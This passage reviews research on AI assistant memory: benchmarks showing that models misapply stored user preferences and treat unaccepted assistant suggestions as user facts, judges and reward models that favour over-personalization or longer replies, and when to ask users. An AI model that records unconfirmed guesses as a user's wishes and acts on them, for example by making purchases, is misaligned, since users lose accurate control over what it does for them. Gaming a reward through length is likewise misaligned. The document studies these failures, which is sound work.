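*CUPID*, the benchmark in which models inferred preferences from 756 histories, tests the related skill of connecting a preference to the situation it belongs to. It has 252 invented users, each with people, places, tools and activities that affect what they want. One user, a researcher, wants a paper to emphasize classical methods when working with Dr. Chen and computational methods when working with Dr. Park. The simulated user names the relevant person or thing at the start of a session, then hints at the preference by criticizing the replies until one is satisfactory.

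A model reads eight past sessions and a new request, then has to state the preference that applies. Each user's history comes in three versions, all with at least one session that has the same context and preference as the new request. The contrastive version adds a session in which the user had the opposite preference in another context, and the changing version adds an earlier session with the opposite preference in the same context. GPT-4o split the true and inferred preferences into separate points and judged which matched. The table gives F-measures in percent, which again reflect both accuracy and completeness.

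| Model | Consistent | Contrastive | Changing | Given only relevant sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.6 | 54.1 | 54.5 | 76.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.9 | 48.5 | 47.4 | 70.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.2 | 38.3 | 48.4 | 65.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.8 | 24.7 | 37.4 | 52.5 |

Every model did much better when it received only the sessions with the right context. In a manual check of 50 of DeepSeek-R1's worst answers, 86% contained preferences from the wrong context, as if an assistant had given Ana a 50-word explanation of statistics because of last week's outage. For Llama 3.1 405B the figure was 40%, and half of its bad answers were instead guesses based only on the request.

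Most models scored highest on the changing histories, which were supposed to be hard. This is probably because the models gave more weight to recent sessions, and the current preference comes last in these histories. As with recommenders, relying on recency works until an old situation comes back.

Many memory systems store a summary of each conversation, so the researchers also tested summaries. Using them raised Mistral 7B's score by 13 points but slightly lowered the scores of reasoning models. Most of the improvement came from finding more of the true preferences, but many of the inferred preferences were still irrelevant. A summary can record that the user wanted classical methods without helping the model decide whether that preference matters in the current conversation.

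The tested models date from early 2025 or before, so current ones would probably score higher. Real users would be harder to read in one respect, because they often don't mention what is affecting their preferences. The benchmark's users are all invented to have preferences that depend on context, so it cannot measure how common such preferences are among real users.

### A record with evidence and scope

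Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HabitusMem*, put the situation into the stored claim. Each record has four fields: the claim, the evidence for it, its *scope* (the situations in which it should guide an answer), and its status, which is active, superseded or retracted. A record for Ana might look like this:

wants about 50 words per reply | evidence: message 12 | scope: server outages | status: active

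The fields correspond roughly to the quantities in Ben's example. The evidence field shows how many occasions support a claim, and the scope field shows where the larger weight is appropriate. But the records are text, and the system does not calculate weights or probabilities.

A small language model, called the writer, reads the stored conversations and the new request, then writes records relevant to the request. A separate, unmodified model uses those records to answer. The writer starts again from the original conversations whenever the history or the request changes, so a hasty conclusion about Ben's first conversation doesn't have to become permanent. The drawback is that the writer has to reread the conversations each time.

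Lu and colleagues tested the system on 5,000 multiple-choice questions about users with long histories. With one of the two answering models, its accuracy was 53.7%, compared with 48.9% for the next-best memory system and 56.9% for reading the history directly. The evidence, scope and status fields added little, since a version that wrote plain claims without them reached 52.4%. Removing the current request lowered accuracy far more, to 40.0%.

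The training data may explain why the fields added so little. In the largest group of training examples, the writer had to put the preference that the question depended on at the top of its records, and that record's scope was "always" in every example. The writer therefore had little chance to learn when an important preference has a narrower scope.

Buying a gift is weak evidence of the buyer's own taste. Lu and colleagues wrote ten pairs of histories to test this case. In one pair, the user says they have "really gotten into jasmine tea lately", then mentions buying some, either for themselves or as a birthday present for their sister. They later ask for a suggestion for themselves. The expected answer is jasmine tea if they bought the tea for themselves, and something completely new if they bought it for their sister.

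Both answering models got all ten of the first kind right, but one got none of the gift cases right and the other got only one. All ten memories correctly recorded the purchase as a gift for the sister, and the user had also said at the start that they liked jasmine tea, so recommending it was reasonable. The low scores are therefore weak evidence that the models failed to separate the buyer from the recipient. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the expected answer is too strict. Removing the user's opening remark would give a cleaner test, because the gift would then be the only evidence.

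### A preference that came from the assistant

*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a stored preference that the user never expressed. An assistant suggested choosing audiobooks read by their authors over ones read by celebrities. The user ignored this and asked when their passport expired. LangMem, a memory system, then stored the claim that the user "prefers author-narrated audiobooks", along with a supposed example of the user choosing one. When the user later asked for another audiobook, all four models in the test bought the author's version without checking. One model's reply gave the user's preference as the reason.

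In the terms of Ben's example, the assistant had seen zero relevant occasions, so the weight should have been zero. The mistake can also reinforce itself if the user does not object to the purchase and a memory system counts it as further evidence.

The case comes from a benchmark of 160 scenarios with matched histories. The assistant makes the same suggestion in both histories of a pair, but the user accepts it in one and changes the subject in the other. The model should later act on the accepted suggestion and ask about the ignored one. No combination of model and memory system handled both histories correctly in more than 23% of pairs. Chen and colleagues also tested two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, each with two underlying models. Of the ignored suggestions the agents kept in memory, the agents recorded 86 to 100% as confirmed information or as facts about the user.

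The stored memory often didn't show whether the user had accepted the suggestion. With LangMem, an auditor could tell this from the text in only 14% of pairs. Chen and colleagues therefore added a ledger that records who proposed an arrangement, whether the user accepted it, where it applies, and which messages support this. They also added a check of the ledger before important actions. Together these raised the share of pairs handled correctly with LangMem from 17% to 36% for one model and from 21% to 51% for another.

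Users often ignore an assistant's suggestions. In WildChat, a collection of real chats, users did not take up 24.3% of the assistant's proposals and accepted another 41.3% only implicitly. A user who carries on without comment may agree, disagree or not have noticed the suggestion. It is safest to store only that the assistant made a suggestion and the user did not answer it.

### The case for traits

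Narrow claims avoid many of these errors, but they help little in a new situation. Records about outages and evening study do not help an assistant suggest a holiday for Ana. People handle new situations by forming a general impression of someone. *PACIFIC* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a friend who likes new experiences, finds parties draining and avoids small talk. The friend once mentioned a rooftop mixer, so a system that searches for similar topics might recommend another mixer for Saturday. Someone who knew the friend would suggest trying something new with a few close friends.

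Zhao and colleagues propose organizing a user's preferences by the Big Five traits. They tested this on multiple-choice questions where one of four options suits the user. The model was given only preferences from other areas of life, none of which directly answered the question. On PrefEval, an existing benchmark, accuracy was 46.25% with no preferences, 67.5% with five preferences reflecting various traits, and 82.5% with five reflecting the trait relevant to the question.

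They then built their own dataset of 1,200 preferences and questions, divided equally among high and low levels of the five traits:

| Preferences given to the model | Gemma 3 4B | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.75% | 50.5% | 38% |
| Five, various traits | 29.25% | 63.5% | 61.5% |
| Five, relevant trait | 63% | 97.5% | 99.25% |
| Five, relevant trait, plus two unrelated | 61.75% | 95% | 98% |

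These large effects suggest that a model can use a taste in concerts to predict a choice of layover if it has information about what the two have in common. More history was no substitute. Gemini's accuracy was 61.5% with five preferences reflecting various traits and 59.5% with 25. If real preferences are organized in this way, a few well-chosen examples could help an assistant predict what a user wants in a new situation better than a long record of old ones.

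The dataset cannot show whether people's preferences hold across situations, because a language model wrote its users' preferences to express particular traits. One invented extravert enjoys concerts only from the crowd near the stage, so the correct festival ticket for that user is a pass for that area. A real extravert may want a seat, or may want the crowd when with friends and a seat when with parents. The invented users don't vary in this way. Among the students Diener and Larsen studied, how much someone wanted company at work barely predicted how much they wanted it in recreation.

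The highest scores also depend on information an assistant would not have, because the preferences were already labeled by trait and selected to match the correct answer. When the system had to find the relevant preferences without labels, Gemma's accuracy was 30.25% with a standard search method and 43% with one that Zhao and colleagues trained to look for shared traits. Inferring the traits is also difficult. From stated preferences, Gemma recognized every high level of a trait but at most 40% of the low levels, so it might miss that a user prefers routine.

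In a small check of the dataset, fifteen people took a Big Five test and then answered questions matching their own strongest trait. They preferred the option marked correct in 91% of cases. This result is encouraging but limited, because people with the opposite trait did not answer the same questions and might have preferred the same options. GPT-4o-mini, given no information about the user, chose the correct option half the time, twice the rate expected from guessing, so some of these options may be attractive regardless of the user's traits.

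A stronger test would estimate real users' traits from their conversations on some topics and use them to predict the users' choices on others. It should also compare those predictions with the simple method from Ben's example, which needs no theory of personality. If traits predicted choices better, an assistant could combine the two by shrinking its estimate of Ben's preference toward the average for people with similar traits instead of the average for everyone. His trait profile would then matter most in the first few conversations, and his own choices would gradually replace it.

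## Deciding when a remembered preference applies

Acting on a preference can be a mistake even when the preference is real, lasting and correctly stored. Suppose Ana's assistant has learned from dozens of conversations that she wants about one joke in every ten replies, whatever the situation. She now asks it to write a toast for Ben's birthday. Ben likes jokes, and his guests probably do too. Ana's preference is about what she likes to read, but the toast is for other people, and one without jokes would disappoint them.

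Researchers call it *over-personalization* when an assistant uses information about a user in a situation where it makes the answer worse. In this example, the assistant has the right fact about Ana but misjudges when it applies. Most of the studies below therefore give the model the preference directly, so that it can't fail by forgetting or by inferring something wrong about the user.

### One preference, one request, two situations

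For *PairPref*, Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) wrote 1,227 pairs of situations. The two situations in a pair have an identically worded preference and request, but the preference should guide the answer in only one of them. In one pair, the user thinks only mouth-numbingly hot food is worth ordering, and asks what to order at a noodle place. In the first situation, nobody else is eating from the user's bowl. In the second, someone is sharing it and has been hiccuping since trying the table sauce. The model has to infer that the other person can't take much spice and that it should therefore set the preference aside.

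The pairs cover 45 preferences about food, films, activities and other everyday matters. The most common change, made in 296 pairs, is to who the answer is for, as with Ana's toast. Other pairs change who the user is with, the budget, the time available or how the user is feeling. Each model received the preference in a list with 15 other memories, along with an instruction to use memories when relevant without forcing them into the answer.

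Lu and colleagues ran two tests on the same pairs. In the selection test, the model picked one of four replies. One followed the preference, two departed from it, and one answered an unrelated question. Random picks would get both situations right in 12.5% of pairs. In the writing test, the model wrote its own answers, and another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, judged whether each answer relied on the preference and whether it suited the situation.

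| Model | Selection: both right | Writing: both right | Writing: preference used both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4% | 9.3% | 88.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 59.5% | 10.6% | 83.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.4% | 5.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 17.9% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% | 18.3% | 75.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.2% | 13.5% | 81.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 54.1% | 12.7% | 81.2% |
| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 3.6% | 92.0% |

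Most models can often pick out the right reply from ready-made ones but seldom write it themselves. Even on pairs where a model selected correctly both times, it used the preference in both of its own answers 72 to 92% of the time. Lu and colleagues suggest that the ready-made replies help because they show the model that it can set the preference aside.

In one example, a user at a market stall wants advice on which drink to get, and the memory says that they only drink single-origin coffee poured by hand. When the user's wristband had plenty of credit, Claude Opus 5 recommended a pour-over. When the credit covered only the self-serve urn, the model selected the reply that recommended house drip coffee. But when it wrote its own answer, it told the user to skip the urn, spend the credit on something like a pastry, and walk to another café later. The judge counted the written answer as a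 failure.

That verdict is debatable. The stored preference says that the user *only* drinks hand-poured coffee, and a user who means that may well prefer no coffee to coffee from an urn. The pastry is the weaker part of the advice, since credit that just covers urn coffee may not buy one. Whether a tight budget should override a taste depends on how strong the taste is, but the benchmark's answer is fixed without the user's input.

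### Stricter instructions, and how far to trust the scores

Lu and colleagues also tried a prompt explaining that a preference can be true without applying. In the selection test, it cut Claude Opus 5's misuse of preferences from 11.5% to 3.6%, but the model also followed the preference less often where it did apply (67.6% instead of 76.4%). Both rates fell for seven of the eight models. They also repeated the writing test with this prompt on five models. GPT-6 Astra improved the most, from 17.9% to 26.8% of pairs, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro got slightly worse.

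The situations are artificial, and the checks on them are incomplete. GPT-5.5 wrote the pairs, and other models screened them. The researchers then rewrote situations in 107 of a sample of 200 pairs before two people reviewed the sample. The reviewers confirmed the intended answer for all 93 unchanged pairs and for 87 of the 107 rewritten ones. However, the eight models took the test with the original wording. If the sample is typical, the researchers would have wanted to change about half of the pairs behind the scores in the table. No person checked the judge's verdicts on written answers.

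The scoring also leaves out answers that cover both possibilities, such as "choose X if alone, but Y if with company", because they don't commit to either. Excluding these and invalid outputs removed 74 to 216 pairs per model. Some of those answers may have been sensible, but even if every excluded pair had counted as a success, no model would have got more than about 29% right. Mislabeled pairs could hardly explain so many failures either. The more serious worry is that the judge may find a preference in answers that don't use one. Without access to the memories, the models' answers still averaged 8 to 16 out of 100 for using the preference, presumably by coincidence, compared with 65 to 88 with the memories. The gap shows that the judge was detecting real use of the preferences, though perhaps not always harmful use, since both ranges cover both kinds of situation.

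### Relevant is not the same as applicable

A user's love of spicy food is relevant to ordering dinner whether they are eating alone or sharing the dish. A memory system that retrieves facts by their similarity to the request will therefore retrieve the preference in both situations. When Lu and colleagues gave a model only a preference and a request, it recommended using the preference in 99.4% of pairs.

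*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) attributes the misuse of memories to both the memory search and how the model uses the results. The benchmark has 1,700 questions for 20 users with long histories, and tests for irrelevant personal references, excessive agreement and repetitive answers. Adding a memory system lowered scores by 26.2 to 61.1%. The systems returned memories even when a question had nothing to do with the user's history, and the models then gave those memories more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length.

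The search cannot be the whole explanation, since the models in PairPref received the right preference and still misused it. Cutting their list from 16 memories to five did not reliably help. Attention is harder to interpret, because a model may misuse a memory because it attends to it, or attend to it because it is already going to use it. The size of the drop is also partly due to the design of OP-Bench, which penalizes the overuse of memory and hardly rewards good use, so an assistant that remembers nothing is hard to outscore. Hu and colleagues tested five ways of filtering or condensing memories before the model answers. The methods that raised scores the most, by up to 20%, often lowered performance on a separate test of remembering the user, by up to 8.5%.

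An assistant can also apply a preference partially. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, distinguish three ways to treat a preference. The assistant can *ignore* it, let it *support* an answer that also includes general suggestions, or let it *dominate*, so that every suggestion follows it. If someone who loves music with a strong rhythm asks for audio to fall asleep to, the assistant should ignore the preference. People chose "ignore" in 86% of the cases where it was right, while four language models did so in 6 to 38%.

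Feng and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, had the lowest score. GPT-5 did score below the older GPT-4.1 (12% against 28%), but four models are too few to establish a trend, and all four are now dated.

Their proposed remedy uses the wording of the request as evidence. Suppose that, going only by Ana's dislike of jokes, the assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that she wants the toast in her own dry style and a 40% chance that she wants one to suit the party. If she wanted her own style, she would probably have said so, and the chance of her writing simply "a toast for Ben's birthday" would be 20%. If she wanted something for the party, it would be 80%. By Bayes' rule:

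P(her own style | her words) = (0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.27

The actual system uses rankings instead of probabilities. For each possible intention, a language model writes the request the user would have made. The system ranks the intentions twice, by how close these requests are to the real one and by how plausible the intentions are given the memories, then picks the intention with the best combined rank. On failures collected from a commercial assistant, this handled every preference correctly in 73% of cases, compared with 48% for a plain prompt. However, Ana's silence about her own style is evidence of what she wants only if she knows what the assistant remembers. If she has forgotten that it stored her view of jokes, she might assume that it will write in a neutral style, or not think about style at all.

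### Jokes for the loan officer

Style preferences are easier to judge than content preferences. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gave models the memories of ten invented users and 39 formal writing tasks, such as applying to a bank for a loan. Each user had five style preferences. Some suited the task, such as bold type in a letter to a tax official, and others did not, such as emoji or the nickname "Rambo". The last column shows the effect of telling the model to leave out preferences that don't suit the task.

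| Model | Suitable preferences applied | Unsuitable preferences applied | Unsuitable, stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.7% | 86.5% | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.9% | 53.0% | 14.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.6% | 61.2% | 40.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.3% | 41.0% | 21.5% |

Yoon and colleagues report that the models that follow preferences best also misapply them most. The better evidence for this comes from running the same model with and without explicit reasoning. In both model families they tried, reasoning made the model apply more preferences, both suitable and unsuitable. Comparisons between different models give the claim less support. Gemini 3 Pro has the highest rate for both, but the four models in the table differ by at most two points on suitable preferences and by as much as 45 on unsuitable ones. Across all ten models in the study, the two rates correlate at .49,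 but the correlation is only .07 without Mistral 7B, a small model that often applied no preference of either kind.

The stricter prompt worked far better here than in PairPref and lost few suitable preferences. One likely reason is that Yoon and colleagues kept only cases on which all three annotators agreed. Almost anyone can tell that emoji don't belong in a loan application, but deciding whether a companion's hiccups should affect the choice of food requires an inference. A model can also leave out emoji without changing the rest of the letter, but if it sets aside the user's taste in food, it has to suggest a different meal.

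An assistant may not follow a preference even when told what it is. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied preferences about how an assistant behaves, such as how much it explains and whether it asks before acting. They simulated four users, based on characters from two television comedies, through 99 sessions each. At the end, they told some assistants the correct setting. These assistants nearly always selected it, but for the five hardest settings, including "terse", only 60% of their replies followed it well. One assistant selected the setting to hide its reasoning, then added a section giving three reasons for its choice of day. This resembles the gap in PairPref between selecting an answer and writing one.

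Li and colleagues also let preferences differ between work and private life. A memory kept in a text file raised the share of correct settings from 49.6% to 59.2%, compared with 45.2% for random choice. However, for the 18 preferences that differed between the two contexts, the assistants chose correctly in both contexts only 14.4% of the time with the memory, compared with 21.8% without it. In one case, a user asked in a private conversation to handle one task at a time. The file listed this as a general rule, and most of the assistants then followed it at work. With only 18 preferences the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that the memory helped the assistants keep the contexts apart.

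### People judging answers based on their own memories

In all of these tests, the researchers decided beforehand which answer was right. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* instead reports which replies 87 people preferred when the questions and memories were their own. Each participant had ChatGPT write a profile of them from their past conversations and list their recent questions, then added events from the previous month. For each question, a language model wrote one reply with nine retrieved memories in its prompt and one with none. The participants compared the two without knowing which was which. After exclusions, 821 judgments remained.

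| Instruction to the model | Preferred reply with memory | Preferred reply without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they clearly improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memories where relevant and appropriate | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memories wherever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

With the ordinary instruction (middle row), memory made no clear difference. The 3.2-point gap amounts to nine comparisons if each instruction received about a third of the judgments. Pushing the model to personalize made its replies less popular, but the choice of model mattered even more. With the ordinary instruction, participants preferred Claude Opus 5's replies with memory to its replies without it (48.1% to 36.5%), but for Gemini 3.1 Pro they preferred the replies without memory (59.5% to 30.7%).

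These figures come from pairs that were far from typical, so they don't measure the value of memory in everyday use. A language model ranked each participant's 100 candidate pairs and kept the 15 in which memory had changed the reply the most. This left out the many questions for which memory changes little and may have favored replies that used memory too heavily. The instructions also told participants that the replies differed in how they used memory, which could have made them look for signs of its use.

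Two published examples show how hard it is to tell what people were reacting to. One participant asked whether to watch "them" in one sitting or over several evenings. Using memory, the assistant assumed that "them" meant a trilogy of Spider-Man films the person had mentioned, and recommended one film per evening. The participant slightly preferred this reply to the other one. Another participant had to finish a presentation and asked when to work on it. Using memory, the assistant suggested starting at noon, when this person is usually most productive, but the participant strongly preferred the other reply. Noon was a reasonable suggestion based on a relevant fact, but the other reply had a fuller plan, with a rehearsal in the evening and a final check the next morning. The participant didn't explain the preference.

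Individual choices were also inconsistent. In the small retest mentioned earlier, people repeated 68% of their choices overall. They repeated 73.9% of the choices where they had first called one reply much better, and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better, which is not much above the 50% expected by chance.

### A reward model for the use of memory

The same researchers used these judgments to train a reward model that predicts whether a person will prefer the reply with memory. They built it in three steps:

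1. A language model reads comparisons together with the person's choices and proposes criteria that could explain them. Five rounds produce about fifty proposals, which it merges into a short list, in one case of 12 features.
2. For each new pair, the system scores the features. Nine describe the replies in general, such as length and number of headings. The other three concern memory, for example whether a reply assumes more about the user than the request justifies.
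3. A logistic regression learns a weight for each feature.

If *x* stands for the feature scores, *w* for their weights and *b* for a constant, the prediction is:

P(prefers the reply with memory) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w·x))

The researchers tested it on 291 pairs of replies in which the participant had called one much better, always using participants not in the training data. It predicted 72.8% of the choices. GPT-5.2 predicted 58.1% when asked directly which reply the person would prefer, and 59.6% when also given written criteria.

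The advantage is partly due to a weak baseline. Always choosing the reply without memory is right in 55.0% of these pairs, but the better guess depends on which model wrote the replies. Choosing whichever type of reply, with or without memory, was more popular for each of the three models would be right in 187 of the 291 pairs, or 64%, which beats GPT-5.2. The reward model's lead over this rule is about nine points, and it could learn some of the same pattern indirectly, since the models differ in how much they write and how they use headings.

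There is probably still room to improve on 72.8%. A perfect model can be right more often than people repeat themselves, as the earlier calculation for the 68% figure showed. If everyone were equally consistent, its limit here would be about 85%. The paper instead compares 72.8% with the 73.9% of strong preferences that people repeated, as if that were the limit.

The weights are a reason for caution about training an assistant with this reward. The two largest are for headings (0.65) and length (0.57), while the weight for unwarranted assumptions about the user is −0.20. The features are on a common scale, so making a reply one standard deviation longer raises its score almost as much as making it three standard deviations more presumptuous lowers it. An assistant could therefore raise its score more easily by writing longer replies than by using memory more tactfully. Because the weights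 are the same for everyone, the reward would also favor long replies for Ana during an outage, unless another feature offset this.

Still, judges that have never learned from people's choices could do more harm. Participants preferred the reply with memory in 45.0% of the pairs, while GPT-5.2 preferred it in 67.2% and Skywork, an ordinary reward model, in 81.1%. When the researchers removed the memories from Skywork's input, it preferred that reply in only 19.6%. Skywork seems to reward a reply for matching the memories in its input, whether or not the person wanted them used. A developer who used such a judge as the reward would train the assistant to over-personalize.

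### Limits that users and companies set

Users have some control over where their preferences and other remembered information apply. OpenAI added custom instructions to ChatGPT in 2023 for preferences that should apply to every conversation, temporary chats in 2024 for conversations that should stay out of memory, and project-only memory in 2025 for facts that should stay within one project. BenchPreS uses the kinds of preferences that ChatGPT's personalization settings offer, so a user who chooses a humorous tone there may later need to keep it out of a letter to the bank.

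These controls divide memory by conversation or project, but whether a preference applies often depends on something else. Ana could keep her private life out of a project about servers, but her outage and her evening of study both belong in that project. Users would also have to foresee the problem, and few would think to open a temporary chat to keep their own taste in jokes from affecting a friend's toast.

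OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, gives instructions different levels of authority depending on whether they come from OpenAI, a developer or a user. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that when instructions conflict, a model should follow the letter and spirit of the higher-ranking one. Ana's standing preference and her current request both come from her, so this rule doesn't settle a conflict between them. Under the October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025), a later instruction replaces an earlier one of the same rank if it contradicts the earlier one or makes it irrelevant, so the model should write Ana a funny toast if she asks for one.

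Cases are harder when the request and the preference don't contradict each other. "What should I order?" is compatible with a love of hot food, and only the hiccuping companion creates a conflict. An inferred memory also isn't a user instruction in the way a custom instruction is. On the OpenAI Podcast, a speaker described memory as a product feature that the spec does not cover. Under OpenAI's October 2026 reorganization of the spec, models should now serve what people value, and instructions are ordinarily the clearest signal of that, so a model has more reason to find out what Ana's toast is for.

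Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, separates what a user wants right now from the goal behind the request and from the unspoken standards a good answer should meet. Claude should read requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and ask when something is really ambiguous. It should also consider longer-term aims, since some people who ask for help with code want to learn to program and others only want the code. The test is whether they would approve of relying on Claude if they thought about it. If Ana has said that she wants to learn to run servers, Claude has reason to explain its answer when she is studying, but during an outage she would presumably approve of getting just the command.

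### Asking or guessing

When the rules and circumstances don't settle whether a remembered preference applies, the assistant can ask. If the preference applies with probability *p*, using it has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) times the loss from using it wrongly. Omitting it has an expected loss of *p* times the loss from omitting it wrongly. A question is worth asking if the loss from asking is smaller than both of these expected losses.

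Suppose Ana would need ten minutes to repair a toast wrongly written in her dry style, four minutes to tone down a funny one if she had wanted it dry, and half a minute to answer a question. With the 27% chance from the earlier calculation that she wants it dry, the better guess is the funny toast, which would take her an average of 0.27 × 4 = 1.1 minutes to fix, so asking would save her time. With these figures, the assistant should ask whenever *p*, the chance that she wants it dry, is between 12.5% and 95%. If answering took her three minutes, as it might when her attention is on a broken server, asking would never save her time, because the better guess never takes more than 2.9 minutes to fix on average.

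The calculation needs a good estimate of *p*, which the models in PairPref seem to lack when they write. A model that treats the preference as certain to apply will not ask. Yoon and colleagues add that checking with the user suits automated agents poorly, since people expect them to work unattended. But mistakes by such agents can also be more serious, because a letter already sent to a loan officer can't be corrected.

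People also differ in how many questions they will tolerate. Li and colleagues treat this as a separate preference that can depend on context. Someone may be happy for an assistant to act alone at work but want to approve every message to their family. In the researchers' experiments, assistants told to collect information by asking questions mostly asked too few and filled the gaps with assumptions.

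When the user will read something before it takes effect, the assistant can make its best guess and briefly state its assumption, which is less trouble for the user than a question. For example, it could tell Ana, "I put in more jokes than you usually like, since this is for Ben." She loses a few seconds if the guess is right and can correct it with one message if it is wrong. The assistant would also learn something from her correction about when her preference applies, and if it stores that with the preference, it will have less need to ask when she next writes something for a friend.
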